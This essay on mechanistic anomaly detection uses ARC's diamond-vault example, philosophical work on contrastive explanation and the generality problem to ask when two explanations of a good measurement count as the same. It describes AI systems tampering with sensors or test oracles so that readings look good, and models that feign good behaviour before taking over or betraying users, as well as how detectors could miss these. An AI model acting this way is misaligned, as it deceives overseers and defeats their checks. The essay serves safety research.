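# When do two explanations of a good measurement count as the same explanation?

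## The vault example and why explanations must be counted

Measurement tampering means producing good readings by interfering with the measurements instead of achieving the outcome they are meant to indicate. A measurement is any recorded signal that people take as evidence of an outcome they want, such as a camera image or the result of a unit test (a small automatic check of software). A reading is good if it indicates that outcome, whether or not the outcome occurred. Tampering matters in AI safety because developers often use such readings to train and select AI systems, and a system that can act on its surroundings can sometimes also act on the instruments.

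One way to define tampering is as a change in the reason the measurements look good. When nobody has interfered, that reason is usually that the outcome really happened. Tampering makes the measurements look good for a different reason. This definition doesn't require a list of all the ways to tamper, but applying it requires a way to tell whether two causal stories count as the same explanation, and researchers have no agreed rule for that.

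### The diamond in the vault

The standard example is a vault described in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment. A diamond sits in a building full of sensors and actuators (devices that a computer can operate), and robbers try to steal it. The owner can watch the room through a camera but does not know how to work the actuators, so an AI system works them. The core of the system is a predictor, a model trained to forecast measurements. From the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, it forecasts what the camera will show if the system carries out those actions. People judge which forecasts look good, a second model learns to imitate their judgments, and the system searches through many action sequences for one whose forecast scores well.

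Some sequences are simple enough for a person to follow, but for many, people have only the footage to go on. The footage shows a diamond on its pedestal if the sequence stops the robber, but also if it lets the robber take the diamond and puts a fake in its place, or if it feeds the camera a false picture. The search selects for good footage, so it doesn't favour the sequence that stops the robber over the other two, and it can pick a deceptive one even if nobody built a wish to deceive into the system.

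More cameras would help up to a point. Christiano and colleagues recommend many independent sensors but do not want to rely on them, because a capable enough system might defeat them all, and because an owner who must keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the security system itself is already in danger. They look inside the predictor instead. If it correctly forecasts what a camera will show after tampering, something in its computation must reflect the tampering, but that information is hard to extract. Suppose developers add a reporter, a part of the model that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there, and train it on cases that people understand. A reporter that translates the predictor's representation of the room would answer those cases correctly. So would a reporter that predicts what a person would conclude from the footage, and the two give different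 answers only where the footage misleads people.

The vault is a caricature, as its inventors admit, but the same structure occurs in everyday software work. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists shortcuts available to coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run programs. One is "test-oracle tampering", in which the agent changes the tests, the expected outputs or other material used to judge whether its code is correct. The tests then pass even though the bug may still be there.

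### Tampering as a change of reason

In ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), Paul Christiano proposed a way to do without the reporter. It starts from a trusted set of cases in which people are confident that no tampering took place. These cases might come from an early stage of training, when an AI system imitates human demonstrations and people still understand what its actions do. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) formalizes the setup. Each case has several yes-or-no measurements and one true answer, and in the trusted set every measurement equals the true answer. Outside the trusted set, all the measurements can be positive while the true answer is no.

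On the trusted set, the predictor forecasts millions of pixels that together show a diamond. The diamond looks consistent across several camera angles and stays the same from one moment to the next. This regularity is unlikely to be an accident, so something about how the predictor works must explain it. That explanation is the normal reason. When the predictor forecasts a diamond on camera in a new situation, we test whether the normal reason also explains that forecast. If it does not, we treat the case as possible tampering.

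Suppose the diamond normally appears on camera because the cameras pick up light reflected from a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber loops the camera feed, this explanation fails because the cameras no longer receive that light. If the robber swaps in a fake between two frames of video, the cameras still pick up reflected light, but the arrangement of atoms was not stable. The picture stays the same because the robber studied the diamond and made something that reflects light in the same way. ARC also considers a replica that matches the diamond atom for atom, and holds that even here the reason is new. Ordinarily the atoms stay put because their arrangement is stable under small disturbances, whereas here somebody engineered an enormous disturbance to end with the same arrangement it started with. Christiano suggests that if an action really does leave the diamond on camera for the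 normal reason, it is plausible to define that action as not stealing the diamond.

The replica is a good test of the definition because the result depends heavily on how the normal reason is worded. If the normal reason had been only that the cameras pick up light from a diamond-like arrangement of atoms, the replica would have passed.

The general method is called mechanistic anomaly detection. Let f be some property of a model's output, such as whether it forecasts a safe-looking diamond, and let E[f] be its average over the trusted set. For a new input x, the goal is to determine how much of the deviation f(x) − E[f] comes from the factors that account for variation on the trusted set, and how much comes from new ones. Ordinary anomaly detection examines the objects themselves, as when a factory rejects a widget whose dimensions are too far from the average. But a model can process an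 ordinary-looking input in a new way, or a very odd one in the old way. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) starts from the same definition. It uses the trusted set to define "normal" and evaluates a new output by how well trusted samples can explain it.

### Which kind of explanation, and of what

There are two ways to explain why the predictor forecasts a diamond. The first, which ARC calls the teleological explanation, is that developers trained the predictor to match reality, and in reality the camera footage has this regularity. The second, the mechanistic explanation, traces how the finished model's weights, the numbers that fix its behaviour, produce this pattern of forecasts from these inputs, without referring to training. A mechanistic explanation should be available in principle, because training affects the model's output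 only through the weights.

Only mechanistic explanations are useful for catching tampering. The developers trained the predictor to match what cameras show, which explains why it forecasts a diamond both in the honest case and after a successful swap. The two cases therefore have the same teleological explanation.

A mechanism is the organised parts and steps that produce an effect. Two predictors can make the same forecasts by different mechanisms. One might treat objects as basic items with stable properties, while another might simulate physics in detail and derive the persistence of a diamond from the behaviour of photons and atoms. Mark Xu, a researcher at ARC, told Filan (2023) that he hopes to define the relevant mechanisms relative to how the AI system represents the situation. Under such a definition, talk of cameras and atoms is shorthand for the parts of the computation that represent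 them.

Nobody expects to prove that a large model's weights lead to stable diamonds. ARC still wants a mathematical kind of explanation, and its candidate is the heuristic argument, which proceeds step by step like a proof but can be overturned by later considerations. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) illustrates it with twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If we don't know how the primality of x affects that of x + 2, we presume the two are independent and multiply their probabilities, which gives roughly N/(ln N)² pairs up to N. The same reasoning fails completely for x and x + 1, because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even. For twin primes, the known corrections raise the estimate by only about 30 per cent, but without a proof nobody can rule out a larger correction.

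A proof checker gives no answer about a statement until it receives a valid proof. Christiano, Neyman and Xu wanted a program, called a heuristic estimator, that would always return a best guess and revise it as arguments came in. They listed six properties that such an estimator should have and knew of none that had them all, so the notion of explanation behind the vault proposal was unfinished.

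Each appearance of the diamond on camera has its own causal history, which includes particular photons and a particular robbery attempt. If explanations were histories, every new case would have an explanation missing from the trusted set. The normal reason therefore has to be a type of mechanism that many histories can fit. In Xu's example, a model that has learned to add receives two numbers larger than any in its training. If it adds them by the same algorithm, no alarm should sound, even though that exact computation has never taken place before.

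This is harder for guarding a diamond than for addition, because an algorithm for adding has fairly clear boundaries and a way of guarding a diamond does not. Any one history fits many types at once, some narrow and some very broad, and the trusted set contains examples of all of them.

### Redwood's definition

The benchmark paper by Roger and colleagues, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, defines measurement tampering in its glossary without mentioning reasons. In this definition, the AI system does something bad but "purposefully tampers with multiple measurements simultaneously" to appear to do something good. The term covers only measurements robust enough that they could not all fail together by chance, so a joint failure requires some "intention". Read literally, this excludes a robber who loops the camera feed without the AI's help, whereas the change-of-reason definition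 includes him.

According to the glossary, the same act can also fall under other headings. In specification gaming, an AI system does something bad that still earns reward under the rule the developers wrote down. In reward tampering, the training process receives a high reward although the written rule would give a low one. If the written rule gives a point when a diamond appears to be in the vault, an AI system that fakes the appearance is gaming the specification. If the rule gives a point only when a diamond is actually in the vault, the same act is reward tampering, even though nothing but the written rule has changed.

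A definition by reasons avoids that dependence because it is based only on how the good readings came about. Roger and colleagues use this idea in an appendix. Several measurements normally agree because the outcome occurred, but a tamperer has to reproduce the agreement by other means, so the "reason" for the agreement is different. They put "reason" in quotation marks and allow that the intuition may be incoherent.

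### Two ways to miscount

If the description of the normal reason is too broad, tampering and worse things count as normal. Filan gave Xu an example in which an AI system plans to behave well until day 50 and then take over. Every day it checks the date and follows this plan. Training stops at day 40, and on day 50 the system takes over by following the same plan as always. Xu replied that any explanation of its good behaviour in training would have to include the step "the check always finds that it is before day 50", which fails on day 50. He immediately saw a problem with this reply. A model trained only on data from before 2023 will eventually encounter the date 2024, and then something that was always true in training also stops being true, but harmlessly.

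A former ARC researcher generalizes the objection in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*. Suppose an AI system has behaved well only because good behaviour served its long-term power, and it betrays its users once betrayal serves that power better. Described broadly, its reason for both is the same, since both serve its long-term power.

A narrow description causes false alarms, where harmless cases are flagged because their explanations count as new. In the same essay, a robber sends a swarm of nanobots, which never appeared in the trusted set, and the AI system builds its own swarm to shoot them down. The diamond falls back into place, but it is unclear whether it stayed in the vault for the usual reason. The essay's author suspected that even a slightly different drill would set off the alarm, while others at ARC expected it to take something more outlandish. Without a working algorithm to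 test, the author was not sure that this was a real disagreement.

ARC recognised this difficulty from the start. If nobody attempts a robbery in the trusted set, a clever defence against the first robber may look as abnormal as a faked picture. Counting explanations very finely causes trouble even when circumstances don't change. A predictor might have a billion separate heuristics for expecting objects to stay put, each responsible for a billionth of the cases. Each heuristic would then be as rare as undetected tampering might be, so rarity alone could not distinguish the two.

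False alarms are a bigger problem when conditions change. Xu pointed out that if new cases come from the same distribution as a million trusted ones, one can flag everything never seen before and still raise a false alarm only about once in a million cases. More data lowers the rate further. This no longer holds when robbers change their methods, which is when the owner most needs the system to do something new. Christiano replied that a system confined to familiar mechanisms could still be very capable, and that better ways of picking out "the diamond is safe" might remove the problem.

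Those better ways have not yet been found. In a later overview of the agenda, a researcher at ARC writes that nobody has turned the idea of looking good "for the right reasons" into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, and that the work is mostly on hold. Christiano still expects explanations of regularities to help define training objectives in terms of their causes, as he writes in a footnote to *Returning to ARC*, which announces his return as executive director.

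The number of explanations in a case like the vault depends on three choices, and a trusted set does not determine any of them. The first is which fact to explain. The nanobot defence is a new explanation of why the diamond is still in the vault, but it doesn't change why a diamond that is in the vault shows up on camera. The second is the level of detail. "Something made the cameras show a diamond" covers both the looped feed and every night when nothing happens, while a description that includes the make of the robber's drill separates cases that nobody wants to separate. The third is how much two mechanisms can overlap and still count as different. A robber who leaves a fake on the pedestal replaces only the stone and still relies on the real cameras, wiring and reflected light.

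## What is being explained: the whole situation or only the good reading

ARC's vault proposal includes a causal diagram showing three ways the diamond can end up looking safe. Nobody may try to steal it. Somebody may try, and a clever defence may stop them. Or a robber may take the diamond and tamper with the sensors so that their readings stay the same.

Suppose the trusted set contains only quiet nights, when nobody tried to steal the diamond, and the system then stops its first robber. If we are explaining why the diamond is still in the vault, the explanation is new, because on quiet nights the diamond stayed there without any help. If we are explaining why the camera shows a diamond when there is one in the vault, the explanation is the same as before, because light still travels from the diamond to the lens. Both answers are correct, so whether the defence has "the same explanation"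 as a quiet night depends on which of these facts we are explaining.

### How the contrast changes the explanation

Philosophers of science met this problem in ordinary why-questions. Alan Garfinkel's best-known example is a story about the American bank robber Willie Sutton, which the blog post *50 words for snow 6* calls apocryphal. A priest asks Sutton why he robs banks, and Sutton replies that banks are where the money is. The priest wants to know why Sutton robs banks rather than living honestly, but Sutton explains why he robs banks rather than, say, grocery shops.

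In *The Scientific Image*, Bas van Fraassen (1980) notes that "Why did Adam eat the apple?" can mean why Adam ate it rather than someone else, why he ate the apple rather than some other fruit, or why he ate it rather than hand it back to Eve. "Because he was hungry" is a good answer to the third question but a bad answer to the second. Van Fraassen calls the set of alternatives that a questioner has in mind the contrast class. Changing the contrast class can even leave a question without an answer. If a mother asks why her eldest son, alone among her sons, has paresis, a disease that sometimes follows untreated syphilis, the answer is that he had untreated syphilis. But if every member of his country club also had untreated syphilis, this does not explain why he got paresis and the other members did not.

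Fred Dretske had made a similar point in 1972 about reasons for acting. Roche and Roche describe his example in *Dretske on self-knowledge and contrastive focus*. Clyde, a contented bachelor, will inherit a great deal of money if he marries by thirty. He marries Bertha, an archaeologist who spends eleven months a year abroad. The inheritance is his reason for marrying, but not for marrying Bertha, whom he chose because he could go on living much as before. Dretske concluded that such a reason explains only the part of the statement that carries the contrast.

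Van Fraassen argues that no single explanation can be complete enough for every contrast, so a fuller explanation would not remove the need to choose one. He uses an example from Norwood Russell Hanson, in which several experts explain a death on the road. The doctor cites a haemorrhage, the barrister the driver's negligence, the carriage-builder a defect in the brakes, and the town planner the tall shrubs at the turning. The planner takes the bad brakes as given and considers what would have happened with a clear view, while the carriage-builder takes the shrubs as given and considers what would have happened with better brakes. Since each holds constant what the other varies, their answers do not combine into one larger explanation. Van Fraassen says that an all-knowing being would have the information to answer any such question, but that this information would not itself be an explanation.

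*Explanation's Many Contrasts*, a thesis chapter from Leiden, says philosophers now commonly accept that most or all explanations involve contrasts. This does not make explanation a matter of taste, because the facts determine the answer once the question is fixed. For van Fraassen, context only selects among factors that science already counts as relevant.

A why-question must specify the kind of factor it is about as well as the contrast. When a father asks why the porch light is on, he may want to hear that the family is expecting guests, or, if he has just rewired the house, that current is reaching the bulb through the switch. The contrast is between on and off in both cases, but he is asking about different kinds of factor. ARC chose the kind of factor for the vault when it asked for mechanistic explanations and set aside teleological ones, but it still had to choose the contrast. Explaining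 why the camera shows a diamond rather than an empty pedestal may require an account of how the system stopped the robber, while explaining why it shows a diamond rather than static requires an account of a working camera. To detect tampering, the owner needs to know what makes the picture depend on whether the diamond is there.

### The whole input and the choice of plan

The broadest option is to explain the whole input, which in the vault means the footage so far and the proposed actions. An alarm based on this explanation would sound whenever something new happened in the world. Filan asked Xu about an AI journalist reporting a short-lived coup attempt in Russia, an event unlike anything in its first million samples. Xu answered that the world is so varied that almost every input is new in some way, and that no alarm should sound as long as the journalist keeps describing what its cameras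 show. The alarm should sound if the journalist starts inventing things, or pretends out of loyalty to Russia that the coup attempt never happened.

Looking at the whole input also misses some tampering. On an ordinary night with an ordinary robber at the door, an action sequence might loop the camera feed even though it resembles hundreds of trusted ones.

A narrower candidate is the system's choice of plan. This suits the fear of deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during training only because doing so serves some other goal. ARC imagines a video predictor that cares only about the number of paperclips. During training it concludes that it must predict accurately to survive, so its outputs vary with its beliefs about the videos. After training it gives deliberately wrong answers to help a robot rebellion, so its outputs vary with its strategy. ARC hopes that an explanation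 of the trusted outputs would fail to explain these later ones, even though the same parts of the model produce both.

Explaining the system's choice of plan works poorly if the system must respond to new threats. Filan gave Xu the example of a system that has always protected the diamond by building walls, until the devil announces that the only way to keep the diamond safe is to beat him at chess. The system has never thought about chess, so its planning is new, and Xu agreed that winning the game was probably a different mechanism from building a wall. But no owner would want an alarm in this case. In Xu's own example, a meteor is heading for Earth, and people want the AI to do something unprecedented to deflect it but do not want it to use the distraction to start a rebellion.

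Explaining the choice also misses the tampering that the vault example was built to illustrate. If the system's search settles on a sequence that loops the camera feed, it does so because the forecast scored well, just as on every other night. Only the reason the forecast looks good has changed.

Charlie Steiner, commenting on ARC's proposal, thought there was "something fishy" about moving from a diamond that stays put for the usual reasons to an AI that decides for the usual reasons. He argued that if a second AI has to check how the first one reasons, a third may have to check the second. Christiano answered that there was no second AI. In the vault example, the thing to explain is the predictor's forecast that, given a proposed action, the diamond will appear to stay.

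Xu had to make the same distinction in his conversation with Filan. He described three components: a policy that proposes an action, the predictor, and a checker that looks for a diamond in the forecast. At first he wanted to explain the output of all three together. To handle the devil case, he suggested leaving out the policy, so that the chess moves would only be an input to the other two. Filan objected that developers would then have to build the network in separate parts or find the border between planning and evaluation inside a network trained as a whole, which looks a lot like the original problem. Xu said he had neither in mind. He thought an evaluator outside the policy would be enough if it could predict as well as the policy, but he had no settled way to ensure this and did not find the hope especially plausible.

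Even a perfect separation would not remove the whole difficulty. To predict that the camera will show a diamond after the game, the predictor has to represent that the system won and the devil left. The explanation therefore still includes the new event, now as part of the reason the diamond is there.

### Why the diamond stayed put

Suppose the fact to be explained is that the diamond is still in the vault. On quiet nights, it is there because nobody came. After the chess game, it is there because the system won, and in the nanobot case, because the system's swarm beat the robber's. The last two are new explanations of a good outcome, and a detector that compared them with the explanation for quiet nights would flag both.

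This choice of fact also doesn't help detect a successful theft. Van Fraassen, following the philosopher Sylvain Bromberger, explains that a why-question presupposes the fact it asks about. "Why did the conductor become warped during the short circuit?" arises only if the conductor did warp then. If the robber has taken the diamond, there is no explanation, old or new, of why it stayed in the vault. The owner would need to know that the diamond was still there before asking the question, and that is what the owner set out to learn.

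In a comment on ARC's proposal, a reader called Vaniver pointed out that guarding a diamond means keeping things as they are, while many of the most important tasks for AI involve bringing about something new. A drug for a cancer that nobody can yet treat cannot cure patients "for the normal reason", because there are no earlier cures to compare it with. Christiano replied that the patient should appear on camera for the normal reason but need not stay healthy for the normal reason. He added that he was surer of his research focus than of this strategy. He thought the problem was hard and worth solving even without new situations, and he doubted that anyone could say much about new situations before solving the easier version.

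The reply works for the drug because healthy people already exist, and a trusted set can include measurements of them. Vaniver had foreseen this reply and wondered whether it would extend to designs for a Dyson sphere, a structure built around a star to collect its energy. Nobody has taken a good reading from a working Dyson sphere, so there is no normal reason for such a reading to look good unless engineers can break it down into smaller readings that do have trusted examples. Christiano's reply did not address this part of the objection.

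### Any reason for the diamond, the normal reason for the reading

Xu described the same idea to Filan as a general aim. The diamond may be in the vault for any reason, but it must appear on camera for the normal reason. The diamond stands for people who are alive and well, and Xu wanted an AI to be free to protect them with a new kind of shield or a complicated military campaign. But the connection between their being well and their looking well must not change. The fact to be explained is then the good reading, given the state of the diamond. A looped feed fails, but the chess game and the nanobot defence pass because in both cases a real diamond reflects light into a working camera.

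Xu named the main risk himself: the distinction between "any reason" and "the normal reason" might turn out to make no sense.

Even if it does make sense, it produces false alarms of its own, because some harmless changes affect the measurements. Filan asked Xu to imagine two people who watch camera feeds to check that humanity is flourishing. An AI might keep them from falling ill, help them concentrate, or make their electronics more reliable. Each of these would help them see the truth, but would also change how their good reports come about. Filan worried that almost anything good an AI did might improve some sensor.

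Xu's fallback was to leave all such upgrades to people. They could still ask the AI for a strawberry or some iron, because those things appeared during training and have a normal reason for appearing, but he found it unclear how they could ask for a better camera. If they added a sixth camera to the original five, the AI would ignore it until they supplied a new trusted set of cases covering all six, which they could check with the original five. This seems workable if people change the sensors gradually and always leave some alone. If they replaced every camera at once, they might have no trusted instrument to start again with.

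The more serious difficulty is identifying "the state of the diamond" in the first place. With one camera, the normal explanation of a good reading is a chain: nobody takes the diamond, so it sits on the pedestal, so light in a certain pattern reaches the lens, so a signal runs down the wire and a picture appears. In the trusted set, these links always occur together, and nothing in the data shows that the owner cares about the diamond being on the pedestal rather than one of the other links.

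If we take the wanted event to be that nobody attempted a theft, a successful defence counts as abnormal. If we take it to be light in a diamond pattern reaching the lens, a convincing fake counts as normal. If we take it to be the signal in the wire, a false signal fed in at the camera end also counts as normal. ARC therefore gave up on defining "the diamond is safe" as the normal reason for a single sensor to fire, because that definition cannot distinguish one point on the causal path from another.

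### Why several readings agree

A second sensor helps because a different causal chain connects it to the diamond. Suppose the diamond also sits on a pressure plate. Light connects the diamond to the camera and weight connects it to the plate, so the two chains meet at the diamond when we trace them backwards. ARC therefore proposes to explain why the two readings are good together, and to identify the wanted event with their nearest common cause. Quiet nights and foiled robberies differ further back, but in both the camera and the plate respond to the same diamond. A robber who doctors the camera and then the plate produces the two readings separately. ARC tests for this difference by dropping parts of an explanation and checking which readings still follow.

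One of the toy problems in the same proposal shows why the agreement can need explaining even when the individual readings do not. It uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to fixed rules, in which a small pattern called a glider travels diagonally. One sensor sits at position (25, 25) and a second at (75, 75). In every trusted case where the second sensor shows a live cell exactly 200 steps after the first, a single glider has travelled from one to the other. Someone could instead send in two gliders, timed to hit the two sensors 200 steps apart. Each sensor would still show a live cell for the normal reason, that a glider hit it, and only the 200-step interval would have a new explanation.

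Agreement is the most promising of these candidates. It doesn't flag the chess victory or the nanobots, and it can be used without first finding the diamond inside the predictor. But it also raises false alarms. Filan's two observers might agree more often because the AI helped them talk to each other, which is a new but harmless reason for their reports to match.

It also misses tampering in which a single false cause replaces the real one. If a robber leaves a fake with the right look and weight, the camera image and the plate reading both trace back to the fake. More sensors, such as ones for hardness or heat conduction, would make the fake harder to build, but a good enough fake would still be the common cause of all the readings.

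Filan suggested that the AI itself could be another common cause. If a capable AI wants it to look as though there is a diamond, that one desire explains both readings. Xu replied that an explanation needs more detail, because wanting a result does not produce it, and the action still has to interfere with one sensor and then the other. He said he found the point confusing, partly because an AI might have been aiming at appearances all along, which would make it hard to know whether the trusted set is clean. He considered starting with a randomly initialized policy, which is too incoherent to hack every sensor, and asking whether the diamond appears for the same reason under the trained policy. In the end he preferred to set policies aside and discuss a plain predictor.

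### Explaining the predictor or explaining the world

The candidate explanations so far concern diamonds, lenses and plates, but ARC wants an explanation of a computation. In the comments on ARC's proposal, Ramana Kumar, an AI safety researcher, distinguished two explanations of the forecasts on the trusted set. One, which he labels ɸ, is about the world: there was a diamond in the vault, the cameras worked, and the predictor models such things roughly as people do. The other, π, traces how particular circuits in the predictor turn these inputs into forecasts of a diamond. Kumar worries that on a new input π might still explain the forecast while ɸ is false. Some group of circuits might behave like a belief in lasting objects on every trusted case without being about lasting objects, or the predictor might use a concept of "diamond" that people would reject if they understood it. The forecast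 would then pass the test as having the normal reason, although the diamond was gone.

This would be a problem for every candidate above, because it arises in matching any fact about the vault to its counterpart in the predictor. Vikrant Varma gave a possible example in the same discussion, in which the predictor has an alien notion of object permanence and a robber that is itself an advanced AI exploits it.

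Christiano was willing to assume that the predictor's concepts were arbitrarily strange. But he did not accept that ɸ was an explanation in his sense, because it only asserts that the predictor works, whereas a heuristic argument must set out which activations are correlated and why that leads to the forecasts. He also pointed out that his method raises the alarm if any adequate explanation of the trusted set fails on the new input, so a broad explanation that covers both cases does no harm as long as a narrower one covers only the trusted set. And if the predictor is wrong about what the cameras will show, developers can train it on the new data. Kumar therefore needs a case in which the forecast is right, the diamond is gone, and no adequate explanation of the trusted forecasts separates the new input from the old ones.

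Kumar suspected that the proposal ruled out counterexamples by definition. A counterexample would need a predictor that "knows" the diamond is unsafe while the usual explanation of its forecast still applies, and that knowledge would seem to exclude the usual explanation. Christiano disagreed, arguing that people can look for models that intuitively do know the difference between two mechanisms even though no heuristic argument distinguishes them. They can also look for a plausible story in which training produces a complex plan to tamper with sensors and no heuristic argument distinguishes the plan from normal behaviour. Once a working method exists, they can try it on real models.

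Christiano asked Kumar for a concrete case, with invented physics if necessary. It should specify what is happening in the world to make the diamond look undisturbed, whether a fake, a doctored camera or something people have no words for. It should also describe a circuit, and an explanation of it, that naturally covers both this event and an ordinary diamond sitting still. Christiano could not construct such a case and tentatively believed that it was impossible. But he accepted that nobody could settle the matter confidently without a satisfactory notion of heuristic argument, so the lack of a counterexample is only weak evidence that the gap is harmless.

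## How the level of detail changes the count

Suppose two people agree on the fact to explain, that the camera shows a diamond tonight. If they look back over a year of such nights, they may still count different numbers of explanations, because one describes the mechanism in more detail than the other.

### The two extremes

At a given level of detail, two cases belong to the same class if one description fits the mechanisms behind both. A detector working at that level raises an alarm when a new case falls in a class with no trusted cases. Adding detail can split a class but cannot merge two, so the number of explanations never falls as the description gets finer. The number of alarms never falls either, because a case that is new at one level is also new at every finer level.

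At the finest level of detail, the description includes every pixel and every number the model computes to make its forecast. No two nights match, so each has its own explanation and the alarm sounds every night. A detector at this level only checks whether the exact input has come up before, instead of testing mechanisms. A list of old inputs would do that without anyone looking inside the model.

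The coarsest description, that the system did what gets good readings, fits every case. It is true whether the system bars the door or loops the camera feed. At this level of detail there is only one explanation, so the alarm never sounds.

The owner needs a level of detail in between, at which harmless new cases share a class with trusted ones and tampering does not. Such a sorting always exists in principle, because we could put all the honest cases in one class and all the tampering in another, but we would already have to know which cases were tampering. It is hard to find a rule that picks the level without that knowledge. We also cannot simply add detail step by step until the sorting looks right, because many descriptions do not lie on a single scale. One may be detailed about the robber's tools and vague about the camera's wiring, while another is the reverse.

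### The adder and the day-50 check

A middle level of detail works for addition. Xu's adder receives two numbers larger than any in its training. If we describe what it does to each digit, this sum is new. If we say only that it produces a total, we cannot tell it from a model that looks up small sums in a memorised table and guesses the rest. Describing the algorithm avoids both mistakes. The philosopher Lyons, in *Algorithm and Parameters*, makes the same distinction for multiplication, which can be done by three algorithms: looking up the product in a very large table, adding one number to itself repeatedly, or working digit by digit as children learn at school. Lyons argues that psychologists who ask whether two tasks use the same process are usually asking whether they use the same algorithm.

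The algorithm is the wrong level of detail for Filan's day-50 model, which checks the date every day and follows its plan. The model runs the same algorithm on day 3 and day 50 with a different date, just as the adder runs the same algorithm with different numbers.

Xu's reply to Filan adds detail to the explanation by including the date check that fails on day 50. He suggested turning this into a possible rule, which is to always raise the alarm when something that was essentially constant in training later takes a different value. We would need to know only that the check has flipped, not what the model does afterwards.

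For the same reason, the rule flags a harmless new year, as Xu saw. Counting only the constants that the explanation relies on would fix this for a model that never uses the date, because its explanation needs no lemma about the date. But language models use dates in many ways. Filan mentioned Sydney, the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing, which argued with users who insisted that the year was 2023, something no user had told it in training. A full explanation of how such a model answers questions probably includes a step about the year. In both cases, a value that the model reads stays constant through training and later changes, and the model's behaviour changes with it. Only one of the changes is harmful, which is what the owner wanted the detector to find out.

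Xu also described a way to use a fine level of detail. People list every mechanism that occurred in training, flag everything else, inspect each flagged case, and add its mechanism to the list if the case is harmless. The new year would then cause a few alarms in January and none afterwards. This works if the world changes slowly and people can judge the cases they inspect. Xu restricted it to settings where the AI does not have to take novel actions that people don't really understand, so it helps little with an unprecedented robbery.

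### New tasks and old plans

Filan also objected to very coarse descriptions. He imagined a robot in charge of the Russian army on the day part of that army rebels. The robot has never had to think about such a problem, much as a person learning chess has never had to think about tempo. If we describe its reasoning as working out what the situation requires, we can still say that it reasons as it always has. But Filan argued that such a general description also fits a system that is always waiting until it can take over, and then does so.

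Xu called this an "extremely valid objection". The answer he had given about day 50 seems to apply, since "I cannot take over yet" was true in every trusted case and is now false. But "no part of my army has rebelled" was also true in every trusted case, so the takeover and the loyal defence either both count as new explanations or both don't, depending on whether a changed constant makes an explanation new. Xu then narrowed the fact to be explained to how the diamond comes to appear on camera, but he did not name a level of detail at which only one of the two cases counts as new.

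Narrowing the fact we want to explain can make the level of detail matter less, but we may still have to choose one. Suppose a robber uses a new kind of drill. If we are explaining why the diamond is still in the vault, "the system stopped a robber" covers both the old drill and the new one, while "the system reinforced the door against a steel bit" covers only the old one. If we are explaining why a diamond in the vault shows up on camera, the drill mostly doesn't matter. But it may fill the air with dust or make the lamp flicker, and then we have to decide whether the normal reason involves light from the lamp or light of a certain steadiness.

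Filan's objection also applies to the scheming model in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, by the former ARC researcher Matolcsi. A narrow definition of the model's usual reason causes false alarms, and a broad one also covers the betrayal. One could answer, as Xu did about day 50, that a constant has changed, since betrayal never benefited the model in training and now it does. But this answer is weaker if the model committed small, unnoticed acts of subversion during training, which Matolcsi says may have happened. Betrayal would then have sometimes benefited the model before, so there would be no constant to change.

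He allows that some way of drawing the line may catch the betrayal without too many false alarms. But he never understood why ARC believed such a line had to exist, and he finds the specifics hard to argue about while so little is known about the detection algorithm. His argument shows that one narrow definition and one broad definition fail, but not that every definition between them does.

### The generality problem

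Epistemologists, who study knowledge and justified belief, have faced a very similar choice since the 1970s. It arises for process reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if and only if the process that produced it reliably leads to true beliefs. In *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, Conee and Feldman (1998) test the theory on an ordinary case. Smith, who is good at identifying trees, looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple, and believes there is a maple near the house. Her belief is clearly justified, so the process behind it should be reliable. But the events in her eyes and brain happened only once, so they have no success rate. Only a repeatable type of process can be reliable or unreliable.

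Smith's process belongs to endlessly many types, and some are more reliable than others. Forming a belief by sight is fairly reliable, and judging from maple-like leaves that a maple is near is more reliable still. Smith is also naming the species of a tree behind a solid obstruction, in this case a window pane, and processes of that type usually go wrong. The generality problem is that reliabilists cannot say whether Smith's belief is justified until they say which type matters.

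The generality problem has the same two extremes as the vault. *The Generality Problem Naturalized* (Olsson 2011) gives Feldman's names for them. In the single-case problem, the type of belief-forming process is so narrow that it has only one instance, so it is perfectly reliable if the resulting belief is true and perfectly unreliable if the belief is false. In the no-distinction problem, the type is so broad that it covers beliefs of obviously different quality.

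Conee and Feldman set three conditions for a solution. It must follow from a general rule instead of case-by-case choices, the rule must sort beliefs defensibly, and it must sort them by how the process works, without slipping in another standard of justification. They compare appealing to "the relevant type", with no rule for finding it, to saying that "the suitable type" of horse wins races and then calling whichever horses win suitable. They also reject a theory with just two types, "belief based on adequate evidence" and "belief based on inadequate evidence", because it is reliabilism in name only. The scheme that puts honest cases in one class and tampering in the other fails for the same reason.

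In *The Temporal Generality Problem*, Weatherson separates two moves that a reliabilist has to make, one from the belief to the particular process that produced it and one from that process to a type. Each move has more than one possible result. The vault's owner makes two similar moves, starting from a good reading instead of a belief. The owner first goes from the reading to its particular causal history and has to decide how much of that history to include, which is part of choosing the fact explained. The owner then goes from the history to a type of mechanism, which means choosing a level of detail. The reliabilist then asks how often processes of the chosen type lead to true beliefs, while the owner asks whether mechanisms of the chosen type occur in the trusted set.

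This last step makes the vault case harder than the case of Smith's window. A broad type such as seeing sometimes fails, which gives reliabilists a reason to divide it into types such as seeing in good light and seeing in bad light. A trusted set contains no tampering, so every type of mechanism in it has a perfect record, even the broad type "did what gets good readings", and the owner has no reason from that record to prefer a narrower type.

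### Which answers carry over

James Beebe's answer to the generality problem depends on such failures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* describes Beebe as starting from the broadest kind of algorithm that fits the process and narrowing it until no further division would make a statistical difference. Every reading in the trusted set is accurate, so this procedure stops immediately there and the day-50 model keeps its broad type. If the owner could include all future cases, the procedure would divide the model's behaviour at day 50, but an owner who had those cases would not need the procedure.

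Other reliabilists hoped psychology would single out one type. William Alston held that only one function is really at work when a person forms a belief. Conee and Feldman replied with the example of a pot of water boiled at sea level. The same events are a case of boiling water at sea-level pressure, of boiling water, and of boiling a liquid. All three descriptions are accurate, and nothing in physics makes one of them the real one.

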